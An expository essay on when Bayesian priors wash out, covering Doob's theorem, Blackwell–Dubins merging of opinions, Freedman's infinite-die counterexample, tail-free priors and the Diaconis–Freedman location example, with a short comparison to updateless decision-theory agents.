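# When Bayesian Updating Does Not Wash Out the Prior

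## When priors wash out, and the contrast with updateless agents

In Bayesian inference, an agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis it considers and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule when it observes evidence. Statisticians use this method to estimate unknown quantities, and many economists and philosophers treat it as the standard of rational learning. The persistent difficulty is the choice of initial probabilities. The standard theory requires only that they be consistent with one another, so two agents can see the same evidence, make no mistake, and still disagree.

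The usual reply is that the disagreement is temporary, because differences between starting beliefs fade, or "wash out", as shared evidence accumulates. Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019) traces this reply to the statistician Leonard Savage. Theorems support it, but only under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, an agent that updates correctly can remain influenced by its starting beliefs for a very long time, or forever. Washing out also matters to a dispute in decision theory. Some theorists have proposed "updateless" agents, which make every choice using their starting probabilities, and critics object that such agents give up the protection that washing out provides.

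### Bayes' rule and one coin

Suppose a coin is either fair or of a kind that lands heads 30% of the time, and an agent gives the second possibility a probability of 10%. That figure is its prior, the probability it assigns before the evidence. The coin lands tails. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence observed, here 0.7 for the biased coin and 0.5 for the fair one. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability after the evidence:

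P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator is the overall probability of tails, 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.52. The agent's probability for the biased coin therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.07 / 0.52, or about 0.135. That posterior is the prior for the next toss.

More often the chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1, and the prior is a curve over that interval. The Beta family of curves is convenient because updating only requires addition. An agent with a Beta(a, b) prior expects heads with probability a / (a + b), and after k heads in n tosses its posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The numbers a and b therefore act like counts of imaginary heads and tails.

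Two agents watch tosses of the same coin. One has a Beta(1, 1) prior, which spreads probability evenly over all biases and has a mean of 0.5. The other has a Beta(40, 10) prior, which has a mean of 0.8 and counts as much as 50 observed tosses. After 300 heads in 1,000 tosses, their estimates are 0.300 and 0.324. After 30,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, they are 0.3000 and 0.3002. The second agent's posterior mean is a weighted average of its prior mean and the observed frequency. The prior mean's weight is 50 / 1,050, or nearly 5%, after 1,000 tosses and about 0.05% after 100,000.

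Comparing the two means understates how much the agents still disagree at the earlier stage. After 1,000 tosses, the first agent gives a probability of about 79% that the long-run frequency of heads is below 0.312, while the second gives about 21%. The largest such gap over all events the agents could be asked about is their total variation distance, which is about 0.58 after 1,000 tosses and about 0.07 after 100,000. So whether the prior has washed out depends on the question as well as the amount of data. The prior stops mattering sooner for an agent who only has to bet on the next toss than for one who has to bet on the long-run frequency to three decimal places.

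### Why evidence usually wins: log odds

The mechanism is easiest to see with two rival hypotheses, A and B, and independent observations x₁, …, xₙ. Dividing Bayes' rule for A by Bayes' rule for B cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log [P(A | x₁…xₙ) / P(B | x₁…xₙ)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | A) / P(xᵢ | B)]

The log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the accumulated log-likelihood ratio. The prior contributes a single fixed number to this sum, and each observation adds another term.

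If A is true, the average size of each new term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of B from A. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) define it, for distributions p and q over a finite set of outcomes, as the expectation under p of ln(p/q). It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads against a fair coin, the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.082 per toss. An agent who starts at a million to one against the true hypothesis must make up a deficit of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. That takes about 170 tosses on average, so even an extreme prior can be overcome quickly when the hypotheses make clearly different predictions.

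Overcoming a prior takes far more data when the hypotheses make similar predictions. If the rival is a coin with a 0.31 chance of heads, the divergence falls to about 0.00024 and the same prejudice takes nearly 59,000 tosses to overcome. If the two hypotheses give identical distributions to the data, the divergence is zero and the odds never move from their prior value. And if the agent gave the truth a prior probability of zero, the log prior odds are minus infinity and no finite amount of evidence can offset them.

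If a finite list of hypotheses includes the truth, and each hypothesis makes distinct predictions and has a positive prior probability, the odds against every false hypothesis grow without bound as evidence accumulates, so the posterior converges to the truth. The posterior also converges to the truth on an infinite list if the truth has a positive prior probability. A continuum of hypotheses, such as all the possible biases of a coin, is harder. A smooth prior gives each exact value, including the true one, a probability of zero, and only ranges of values have positive probability. Whether the posterior concentrates in ever smaller ranges around the truth is then a separate question.

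### What Doob proved

The oldest general theorem on when priors wash out is due to the probabilist Joseph Doob, who published it in 1949 with barely a sketch of a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) supplies the details. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution and that the unknown parameter is identifiable, meaning that different parameter values imply different distributions of the data. Under these assumptions and some technical measurability requirements, the prior gives probability one to a set of parameter values at which the posterior is consistent, that is, it concentrates around the true value as data grow without limit.

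The proof first shows that the posterior converges. A Bayesian agent's expectation of its future posterior equals its present posterior, since otherwise it would already have reason to change its mind. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and bounded martingales must converge. The proof then identifies the limit. An infinite run of data gives the frequency of every kind of outcome, these frequencies determine the distribution, and since the parameter is identifiable, the distribution determines the parameter.

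The weak point of Doob's theorem is the phrase "to which the prior gives probability one". An agent certain that a coin is fair satisfies the theorem, because its prior gives probability one to fairness and its posterior is correct if the coin is fair. If the coin has any other bias, the agent will always be wrong. Miller thinks critics make too much of this example, because a sensible prior does much better. If the unknown parameter consists of finitely many numbers and the prior density is positive everywhere, the values at which the posterior might fail form a set of zero volume. He grants, though, that Doob's theorem does not show whether the posterior will be correct at any particular value, and that with infinitely many unknown numbers, the set of values where it fails can be very large even when the prior looks well chosen.

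Clark Glymour and John Earman, whose objections Nielsen reports, pointed out that the theorem proves only that Bayesians are certain they will converge. Earman called this the "narcissistic character" of such results. Nielsen asked when the posteriors for every proposition would converge whatever happens, rather than only "with probability one". He found that for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, this occurs if and only if the prior probabilities of the propositions it learns stay above some fixed positive floor. Coin tossing fails this condition, because both agents above assign the exact sequence observed a probability that shrinks towards zero as the tosses go on. Convergence can therefore be guaranteed without relying on the agent's own probabilities, but only in very few interesting learning problems.

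How much this matters depends on how closely the prior matches what the statistician believes. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, seem right to hold that a statistician who really has a sharply defined prior can ignore failures on a set to which that prior gives probability zero. But most statisticians know only a rough order of magnitude, and perhaps a sign, and pick a convenient curve with the right general shape. A failure with probability zero under that curve may be entirely possible given what they actually believe.

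### Smooth problems with finitely many unknowns

For a large class of everyday problems, a stronger result identifies the values at which learning succeeds. Diaconis and Freedman report that if the model is smooth and has finitely many unknown numbers, the posterior is consistent at a value exactly when that value lies in the support of the prior, meaning that every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. For a coin, the prior must give positive probability to every open interval around the true bias. The Beta(1, 1) and Beta(40, 10) agents both meet this condition at every bias, so both are bound to learn the truth, and dogmatism short of certainty only slows them down.

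David Freedman showed in 1963, using a die with infinitely many faces, that the restriction to finitely many unknowns is essential. Two years later Lorraine Schwartz found a replacement condition, which *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) compares with Doob's. Schwartz required the prior to give positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, meaning the set of distributions whose KL divergence from the truth is below a given bound. She also required statistical tests to be able to separate the truth from distributions outside a neighbourhood of it. Unlike Doob's theorem, hers holds for every value that meets the conditions, without an exceptional set. Much of the modern theory for infinite-dimensional problems builds on her theorem. Using KL neighbourhoods matters because a prior can put probability close to the truth in an ordinary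 sense and still put none on distributions close to it in expected log-likelihood.

### Merging of opinions

Whereas Doob's theorem compares one agent with the truth, a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins compares two agents with each other. Philosophers often cite it when they claim that science produces consensus. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two agents assign to infinite sequences of observations. Suppose that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with probability one according to Q, the total variation distance between the agents' forecasts of the entire future goes to zero as they observe the same data. If the agents give probability zero to the same events, both are certain that they will come to agree. The theorem does not require the observations to be independent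 or the agents to share a model of the data.

The reason is again a likelihood ratio. Each agent has in effect assigned a probability to the history so far, and under absolute continuity the ratio of the two probabilities converges to a finite positive number. Any observation to which the agents assign different probabilities changes the ratio, so once the ratio has settled, their forecasts must be nearly the same.

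QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior, who initially expect heads with probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. On one run of a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads, the distance between their forecasts fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses. In a second exercise, with 80 coins drawn from the sceptic's own prior, the average distance was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The slowest cases were coins that almost never land heads, where the optimist's prior has almost no density. The forecasts were merging in every case, but the theorem doesn't specify how long that takes.

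In the first of these simulations, both agents spread their probability smoothly over all biases, so both give probability zero to the long-run frequency being exactly 0.65. The coin's true distribution therefore violates the condition of Blackwell and Dubins' theorem, and the theorem does not apply to that run. The two agents still merge with each other, because in smooth finite-dimensional problems both posteriors take on the same bell shape around the observed frequency (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). Their forecasts of the next toss also converge to 0.65. But their forecasts of the entire infinite future stay at the maximum distance, 1, from the truth, because neither will ever give positive probability to exactly 0.65. Few purposes require that kind of accuracy, but the example shows that agents can agree with each other without being right, even in the most favorable setting.

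The absolute continuity condition is hard to relax. If two agents are certain of different biases, 0.30 and 0.75 in QuantEcon's example, their opinions never merge. More generally, *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary. It also shows that the theorem relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable collection of exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms for rational preference do not include this rule, so two agents can satisfy them, start with compatible opinions, and still disagree persistently. This is a problem for a defence of Bayesianism that began with Savage.

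Nielsen and Rush Stewart go further in a chapter arguing that rationality does not require two agents to rule out the same events. Under a slightly weaker assumption, they prove that each agent must assign probability one to ending in either consensus or polarization, and in some cases must give polarization a positive probability.

### What merging leaves out

Even where the theorem applies in full, it concerns only future observations, and agents often care about something else for which those observations are a clue. Nielsen calls the relevant condition "complete" evidence, meaning that the data must eventually settle, to any degree of precision, every proposition to which the agent assigns a probability. Tosses of a coin settle its long-run frequency of heads but not whether it is a nickel. If one agent is 90% sure that it is a nickel and another is 10% sure, and both think denomination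 is unrelated to bias, then 100,000 tosses will bring their forecasts of future tosses together but leave the 90% and the 10% unchanged.

Shared data can even create a disagreement of this kind. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart adapt from earlier work, two agents agree that a coin is fair and that the toss is independent of an event G, but one gives G a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. Both therefore give a probability of one half to the proposition that the coin lands heads if G is true and tails if G is false. Once they see the coin land heads, the proposition is true exactly when G is true, so their probabilities for it move to 0.1 and 0.9. Both updated correctly, and they still make the same forecasts for the coin.

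### Updateless agents

The agents described so far use their posterior to choose each act. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible observation. Before any evidence arrives, or as if none had, it picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior. It then takes whatever action that policy prescribes for the observation it actually makes. Its actions can still depend on evidence, since a policy for betting on a coin can prescribe a bet on tails after 300 heads in 1,000 tosses. But the agent never reweighs the possible courses of events, or branches, in light of what it has seen. A branch that its observations have excluded keeps its prior weight in the choice of policy. This affects behaviour when the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, as in the thought experiment called counterfactual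 mugging.

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth contrasts ordinary Bayesian agents with agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced. Wyeth considers a prior that captures nothing about reality to be just a mistaken belief, and says that an agent with sufficiently mistaken beliefs may never find out. This does not worry him much for agents that update, because he expects that "reasonable priors will eventually reach agreement in practice". He thinks this reassurance does not extend to updateless agents, which he describes as keeping every commitment they would have made at some earlier time, given the chance. The earlier that time, the less the agent knew, and the more any flaw in its prior is magnified. If the commitments also rest on the agent's early beliefs about logic, Wyeth adds, it may follow a stupid strategy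 forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

The objection has force, but its claim that reasonable priors agree in practice is a conjecture, and it depends heavily on what "reasonable" and "in practice" mean. Doob's theorem says only that an agent's own prior makes it confident of converging on the truth. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem says that two agents' forecasts converge if they began by allowing the same events. Consistency at every value in the prior's support holds for smooth problems with finitely many unknowns. Outside those limits, the prior can also keep its influence over an agent that conditions on everything it sees, and this can happen in four ways.

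- **Wrong limit:** the posterior can grow ever more concentrated on a false hypothesis, even though the prior gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true one.
- **Unreachable quantity:** the data can have the same distribution whatever the value of the thing the agent cares about, so that no quantity of data shifts the prior odds.
- **Late arrival:** the evidence can favour the truth by so little per observation that the agent must act long before its prior has faded.
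- **Evidence that never comes:** the observation that would correct the agent may follow only from an act that its present beliefs advise against, or from an event too rare to occur before the decision.

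## Freedman's infinite die: a prior that settles on the wrong distribution

A posterior can settle on a false hypothesis in a problem only slightly harder than coin tossing. Suppose a process yields a positive integer each time it runs, such as the number of tosses needed to get heads. The runs are independent, each integer has a fixed chance, and an agent wants to learn those chances from the results. Diaconis and Freedman call this rolling an infinite die. If the die had finitely many faces, the posterior would converge to the true chances whenever they were in the prior's support. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that this can fail with infinitely many faces.

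### The 1963 result

The result depends on what counts as a neighbourhood. Here, a neighbourhood of a distribution contains every distribution that gives each of the first k faces the same probability to within some margin of error, for some k. The later faces can have any probabilities that bring the total to one. A prior has full support in this weak sense if it gives positive probability to every such neighbourhood of every distribution.

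In Freedman's example the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4. A geometric distribution describes where a process stops if it moves through the integers in order with the same chance of stopping at each one. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution. Yet for almost every sequence of rolls it generates, the posterior concentrates on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. If the parameter is the chance of stopping, the average roll is 4, but the agent becomes certain that it is 4/3.

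Freedman proved that the problem is not limited to these two numbers. If the truth gives positive probability to infinitely many faces, then for any false distribution, some prior with the truth in its support makes the posterior settle on that false distribution. He attributed this to the tails, the probabilities of the high faces. At any stage the agent has seen only finitely many faces but must draw conclusions about all of them, so a prior with a "serious prejudice about the shape of the tails" can keep the posterior wrong however much data arrives.

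### A worked example

A simpler prior in the spirit of Freedman's constructions shows how this happens. Suppose the die's true distribution gives face k probability 2^−k, the chance that a fair coin first lands heads on toss k. The agent puts half its prior on a single wrong distribution Q, the geometric distribution with probability (1/4)(3/4)^(k−1) on face k. The other half goes to capped dice, which have no faces above some number m. The total weight on cap m is proportional to exp(−4^m), and the agent spreads it evenly over all distributions on faces 1 to m.

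This prior has full support. If we cut the true distribution off at face 20 and rescale it, the result differs from the truth by about one part in a million in total variation. The agent gives positive probability to dice arbitrarily close to this truncated one. The same construction works for any other distribution, and a higher cutoff gives a closer match.

Now let the agent roll the die n times, and let M be the largest result so far. Every die with a cap below M gives that result a probability of zero, so the agent must discard it permanently. M keeps growing, because the chance that all n rolls stay at or below m is

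P(M ≤ m) = (1 − 2^−m)^n ≤ exp(−n / 2^m)

Let m be the largest integer for which 2^m is at most n / (2 ln n). The probability that M ≤ m is at most 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum over all n, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one M ≤ m for only finitely many n. From some n on, 2^M exceeds n / (2 ln n), so 4^M exceeds n² / (4 ln² n).

The surviving dice have caps of M or more, and their total prior weight is at most a constant times exp(−4^M). This bound is eventually smaller than exp(−Cn) for any constant C. Their likelihoods can't make up for so little prior weight, because no distribution on the integers gives a sequence of rolls a probability above 1.

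Q also predicts the rolls badly, but the probability it gives them falls only exponentially. The rolls average about 2, so Q gives n of them a probability of about (1/4 × 3/4)^n, or exp(−1.67n). The survivors' weight falls faster than this, so the odds in favour of Q grow without bound and its posterior probability tends to 1.

| Rolls | Median largest roll | Log of survivors' prior weight | Log of Q's likelihood |
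|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | −252 | −16.7 |
| 100 | 8 | −65,500 | −167 |
| 1,000 | 11 | −4.2 million | −1,670 |
| 10,000 | 14 | −268 million | −16,700 |

(The logarithms are natural, and the survivors' weight is a share of the half that went to capped dice.)

After 1,000 rolls the agent will have seen about 500 ones, yet it will be almost certain that the chance of a one is a quarter. Its prior gave some probability to dice that fit those 500 ones very well. But a single roll of 11 ruled out all of them with caps of 10 or lower, and the prior gave so little weight to those with higher caps that even a die that fit the rolls poorly could end up more probable.

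The agent can still learn about a die with finitely many faces, but very slowly. Each roll of a fair ten-sided die shifts the log odds against Q by about 0.38 on average. The prior handicap on ten-faced dice is about 4^10 in log odds, or just over a million, so the agent would need roughly 2.8 million rolls to prefer a ten-sided die to Q. For the infinite die, no number of rolls is enough, because the handicap grows faster than the evidence.

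### How common is this failure?

Freedman proved in 1965 that such failures are typical in a topological sense. Among all pairs of a true distribution and a prior for the infinite die, those for which the posterior is consistent form a meagre set, also called a set of the first category. A set is meagre if it is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if it contains no open region even after its limit points are added. This notion of smallness does not depend on any probability distribution. The rational numbers, for example, are meagre in the real line.

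In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) infers from Freedman's work that the typical prior, in the topological sense, has full support but is consistent only at a meagre set of true distributions.

This is compatible with Doob's probability-one guarantee because a meagre set can have probability one. Belot, for example, describes how to build a meagre subset of the interval from 0 to 1 whose total length is 1. Similarly, the prior in the worked example gives all its probability to Q and the capped dice, which together form a meagre set. For each m, the dice with cap m form a nowhere dense set, since every neighbourhood of a capped die contains uncapped ones. The posterior is consistent at Q and at every capped die, as Doob's theorem guarantees, but the distribution of the fair coin's waiting time is not among them.

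Statisticians disagree about how much to conclude from Freedman's 1965 theorem. Larry Wasserman, in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013), thought that it still had no adequate answer. Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, holds that the only justifiable conclusion is that a condition on the prior is missing. Kleijn seems right about the practical lesson. People don't choose priors at random from a topological space, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often the priors they do choose will fail. But it does refute the idea that spreading probability over every neighbourhood is enough to make the posterior settle on the true distribution.

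*Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses computability theory to study both theorems. It shows that some computable parameters fail to be consistent in the corresponding computable sense, so failures also occur for truths that can be described.

### Tail-free priors

Freedman's own remedy was to choose a prior under which the agent's beliefs about different faces do not interfere with one another. The agent breaks a random fraction off a stick of length 1, and the length of that piece is the chance of face 1. It then breaks a random fraction off what remains to get the chance of face 2, and so on. The fractions are independent. Each must have a positive probability of falling in any open interval between 0 and 1, and their expected values must sum to infinity, which ensures that the whole stick gets used. Priors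 built this way are the simplest tail-free priors, and Freedman proved them consistent at every distribution on the integers.

These priors work because they treat each roll of the infinite die as a series of coin flips. Cut 1 is the chance that a roll stops at face 1, cut 2 is the chance that it stops at face 2 given that it got past face 1, and so on. If the cuts start out uniform, each has a Beta posterior that depends only on how many rolls reached that face and how many stopped there. After 1,000 rolls of the die in the example, the agent has 1,000 observations of cut 1, about 500 of cut 2, and only about eight of cut 8. It remains unsure about the high faces, but an unexpected 11 barely changes its estimate of the chance of rolling a 1.

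An agent with firm opinions can still use this method. Diaconis and Freedman explain that the agent can specify nearly any joint opinion about the first N faces and use stick-breaking only for the rest. This approach can approximate any prior. But Freedman and Diaconis (1983) showed in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that mixing a tail-free prior with a point mass, a lump of probability on one exact distribution, can make the posterior inconsistent.

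Freedman's original prior was easy to dismiss. He and Diaconis admit that he built it "with malice aforethought", and they report that Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use such a prior. The 1983 result matters because it uses a much less exotic prior, which puts a lump of probability on one exact hypothesis and spreads the rest over alternatives. Harold Jeffreys recommended priors of a similar form for testing hypotheses.

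### Schwartz's condition

The worked prior lacks the property that Schwartz's theorem requires, positive probability for every KL neighbourhood of the truth. Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), in *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, set out why that property matters. First divide the likelihood of every hypothesis by the likelihood of the truth. The posterior probability of a set A is then a fraction:

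P(A | data) = (average likelihood ratio over A, weighted by the prior) / (average likelihood ratio over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior)

The numerator is a weighted average over only the hypotheses in A, and it shrinks exponentially if the data can reliably distinguish A from the truth. Under the KL condition, the prior gives weight to hypotheses whose average disadvantage per observation is as small as we like, so the denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The fraction therefore goes to zero for every set A that statistical tests can separate from the truth. The KL condition is enough for the infinite die, but Choi and Ramamoorthi note that further conditions are necessary with continuous densities and a stricter sense of closeness.

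The worked prior fails the KL condition. Every capped die gives zero probability to some roll that can occur, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, however closely it matches the truth on the first twenty faces. The divergence of Q is about 0.29, so any KL neighbourhood with a smaller bound has a prior probability of zero. The uniform stick-breaking prior meets the condition for this truth. The worked prior would also meet it if the agent moved even a millionth of its probability to the exact true distribution. The log odds of the truth against Q would then rise by about 0.29 per roll on average, and the odds would be even after about 46 rolls.

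Schwartz's condition is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Suppose the agent keeps the same capped dice and the same Q, but makes the weight of cap m proportional to exp(−m). Every KL neighbourhood with a bound below 0.29 still has zero prior probability, yet the posterior now converges to the truth. The prior weight of the capped dice not yet ruled out falls only as a power of n, while the best of them gain about 0.29 per roll in log-likelihood over Q. Kleijn gives a more natural example, in which the observations fall in an interval of known width and unknown position. Even a slight error about the position assigns zero probability to some possible observations, which makes the KL divergence infinite. No prior can satisfy Schwartz's condition there, but the posterior is still consistent.

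### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot objects mainly to the Bayesian agent's attitude to these failures. An agent learning a coin's bias is rightly certain that it will converge to the truth, but an agent facing the infinite die is equally certain even if its prior fails at typical truths. Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance ("orgulity"), because Bayesian agents cannot doubt that they will succeed even where failure is the typical outcome.

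Belot's main argument uses a different problem. An agent sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether the sequence is the binary expansion of a rational number. The agent succeeds if its probability for "rational" eventually stays at or above one half when the number is rational, and below one half when it is irrational. No finite string can settle the question, because every finite string is the start of both rational and irrational expansions. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the agent has seen so far, some continuation would bring its probability for "rational" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

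An open-minded agent can fail to learn whether a number is rational. Suppose we show it the digits of a rational number until its probability for "rational" passes one half, then continue with the digits of an irrational number that begins the same way until the probability drops below one half, and keep alternating like this forever. This produces a definite sequence on which the agent never settles on an answer. Belot proves that for any open-minded prior, such sequences are topologically typical. Priors that aren't open-minded also fail on some sequences, yet every agent assigns probability zero to its own failures.

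Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that topological typicality is the wrong standard. By the strong law of large numbers, the proportion of heads in tosses of a fair coin tends to one half with probability one, but the sequences for which this happens form a meagre set. In a topologically typical sequence, the proportion swings forever between values close to 0 and values close to 1. An agent required to give every meagre set probability zero would be certain of such swings before the first toss, and no evidence could change its mind, which would be a stranger kind of dogmatism than the one Belot objects to.

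This is a strong reply to the argument about sequences. However, Cisewski and colleagues acknowledge that Belot never states the standard they attribute to him, and that a referee suggested confining it to hypotheses about chances. On that narrower reading, the law of large numbers is no counterexample, and the infinite die remains a problem. The agent in the worked example and an agent with a tail-free prior are equally confident of converging, but only the second has good reason to be. Neither can tell this from its own degree of certainty, but statisticians can show it by proving how each prior behaves at every possible truth. Belot notes that consistent priors exist for this problem. His charge therefore applies most clearly to an agent that treats its own certainty as sufficient evidence that it will converge.

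Cisewski and colleagues propose measuring modesty by consensus instead. Starting from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem on merging, they ask how wide a range of rival opinions would converge on the truth, on how many questions, and after which shared observations. The agent in the worked example does badly by this measure. After 1,000 shared rolls, it assigns a probability of about 1/4 to rolling a one, while an agent with uniform cuts assigns about 1/2. The test detects a problem but doesn't identify which agent is at fault.

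### Elga's escape, and its price

The certainty of convergence depends on countable additivity, which many Bayesians do not regard as a requirement of rationality. In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) argues that an agent that drops countable additivity can rationally doubt its own convergence.

Elga's example, as Cisewski and colleagues present it, concerns a coin. The agent gives probability one half to the hypothesis that every finite stretch of tosses behaves as if heads had a chance of 1/10, while the frequency over the infinite run is 9/10, and one half to the reverse. If it sees about 10% heads, it becomes nearly certain that the long-run frequency is 9/10. On a sequence whose long-run frequency is 1/10, its posterior therefore converges to the wrong answer, and the agent gives such failures positive probability.

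Cisewski and colleagues dispute this reading. They reproduce the agent's probabilities with a coin whose bias changes at some unknown toss. The agent is certain that the change will come, but gives it probability zero of coming at any particular toss. So whatever the agent has seen, it is certain that the change still lies ahead. It is also practically certain at every stage that it will identify the long-run frequency correctly. The agent is not humble, because it has ruled out in advance ever observing the evidence that would mislead it.

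They grant that other agents of this type do expect to fail. If the coin is fair before the change and has a bias of 1/10 or 9/10 afterwards, the agent's probability for each long-run frequency never moves from one half. But two agents who disagreed about the long-run frequency here could never settle it by tossing the coin. Ruobin Gong and colleagues later argued in *Ergo* that Elga's supposedly modest credences are deceptive, because they support convergence to certainty about a false hypothesis.

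Simon Huttegger's response keeps countable additivity. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), he argues that the worry largely disappears once we interpret convergence as learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. An agent can be certain that it will reach the truth in the limit and still doubt that it will be close after a million tosses. That doubt seems reasonable for a coin, but it would not help the agent with the worked prior, which is typically almost certain of Q after ten rolls.

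## Estimating a centre: the Diaconis–Freedman counterexample

Freedman's tail-free priors are consistent at every distribution on the integers, and statisticians later extended them to measurements on a continuous scale. In 1986, Diaconis and Freedman showed that this consistency can fail when the agent must also estimate a single number. In their example, the number is the centre of a set of measurements, such as the weight of an object measured many times on an imperfect scale. The statistician S. R. Dalal had already suggested a prior of this kind for this task, so the prior that fails was not contrived as a counterexample.

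### The model

Each observation is the sum of an unknown centre θ and a random error:

Xᵢ = θ + εᵢ

The errors are independent and share a distribution G. The agent doesn't know G either, but does know that it is symmetric about zero, so an error of +2 is as likely as an error of −2. Without some such assumption, θ would not be identifiable, because adding 1 to θ and subtracting 1 from every error leaves the observations unchanged.

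The agent uses a standard normal prior for θ and a Dirichlet process for G. A Dirichlet process is a prior over whole distributions, specified by a guessed distribution and a positive number M that sets how much weight the guess gets. Here the guess is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with density 1/[π(1 + x²)] and tails so heavy that it has no mean. It puts half its probability between −1 and 1, so if M is 10, the agent's prior for the chance of an error in that range is Beta(5, 5), as if the agent had already seen five errors inside the range and five outside. To make the error distribution symmetric, the agent averages each distribution drawn from the Dirichlet process with its mirror image.

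This prior on G works well when θ is known. The Dirichlet process is tail-free, and an agent that knew θ could calculate the errors directly from the data. Its estimate of G would then be an average of the Cauchy guess, with weight M, and the observed frequencies of the errors (made symmetric), with weight n. The guess would lose influence as n grew, just as the imaginary coin tosses of a Beta prior do.

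### The theorem

Suppose the true centre is 0 and the errors have a smooth, symmetric density that is zero outside some bounded interval and highest at 0. Diaconis and Freedman proved that for some densities of this kind the agent's estimate, the posterior mean of θ, is inconsistent. For some nonzero number g, after many observations the estimate is close to either +g or −g, each with probability near one half. The sample mean and the sample median both converge to the true centre on the same data.

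The density in Diaconis and Freedman's proof has three peaks, the tallest at 0 and one on either side. It can be positive throughout its interval, so the failure does not depend on gaps in the data. The technical details are in their companion paper, *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986).

### Why the Cauchy guess takes over

A distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is always discrete, with its probability in lumps on separate values, so the agent expects errors to repeat. After n errors, it gives probability n / (M + n) to the next one exactly matching an earlier one, and M / (M + n) to a fresh draw from the Cauchy curve. With M = 10, it expects a repeat about 91% of the time after 100 errors. But measurements from a continuous density never repeat exactly. The agent's prior probability of no repeat among 100 errors is less than one in 10^70.

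That enormous surprise does not correct the estimate of θ. At almost every centre, the 100 errors all have different sizes, so these centres all receive the same penalty, which cancels from Bayes' rule. The agent therefore compares centres as if it were certain that the errors came from the Cauchy curve. The likelihood of θ is then the product of the Cauchy densities at X₁ − θ, …, Xₙ − θ.

The only exceptions are centres exactly halfway between two observations, where two errors have the same size. With 100 observations there are 4,950 such midpoints, and each has positive posterior probability. Diaconis and Freedman therefore write the estimate as a weighted average of the Bayes estimate for known Cauchy errors and an average of the midpoints. Either part can dominate, depending on the true density, and their argument for inconsistency uses densities for which the Cauchy part dominates.

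The Cauchy part is easy to study when the errors can only be +a or −a, each with probability one half. For a proposed centre θ, the average loss per observation is, up to a constant,

H(θ) = ½ ln[1 + (a − θ)²] + ½ ln[1 + (a + θ)²]

If a is greater than 1, H is lowest at θ = ±√(a² − 1) and has a local maximum at the true centre. For a = 2, H is ln 4 at its lowest points, θ = ±1.73, and ln 5 at the true centre. The difference is 0.223 log units per observation, or a factor of about 5 billion against the true centre after 100 observations.

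The next table shows why, using one observation at +2 and one at −2. Each likelihood is relative to the curve's peak height.

| Proposed centre | Distances to the observations | Cauchy likelihood of the pair | Normal likelihood of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 2 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| 1.73 | 0.27 and 3.73 | 0.063 | 0.0009 |

Under the Cauchy curve, one close fit and one large miss are more probable than two moderate misses, but under a normal curve a miss of 3.73 is so improbable that the middle fits much better.

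This calculation covers only one part of the estimator, not the full theorem. *The second coming of Cauchy* (Yao, 2019) gives the same formula but presents it as the limit for the whole Dirichlet model with two-point errors. This seems to be a mistake, because two-point errors repeat. At the true centre every error has size 2, but at any other centre the errors have two different sizes, so the full prior favours the true centre by a factor that roughly doubles with each observation. The agent goes wrong only if we smooth the two points into a continuous density, so that no errors repeat.

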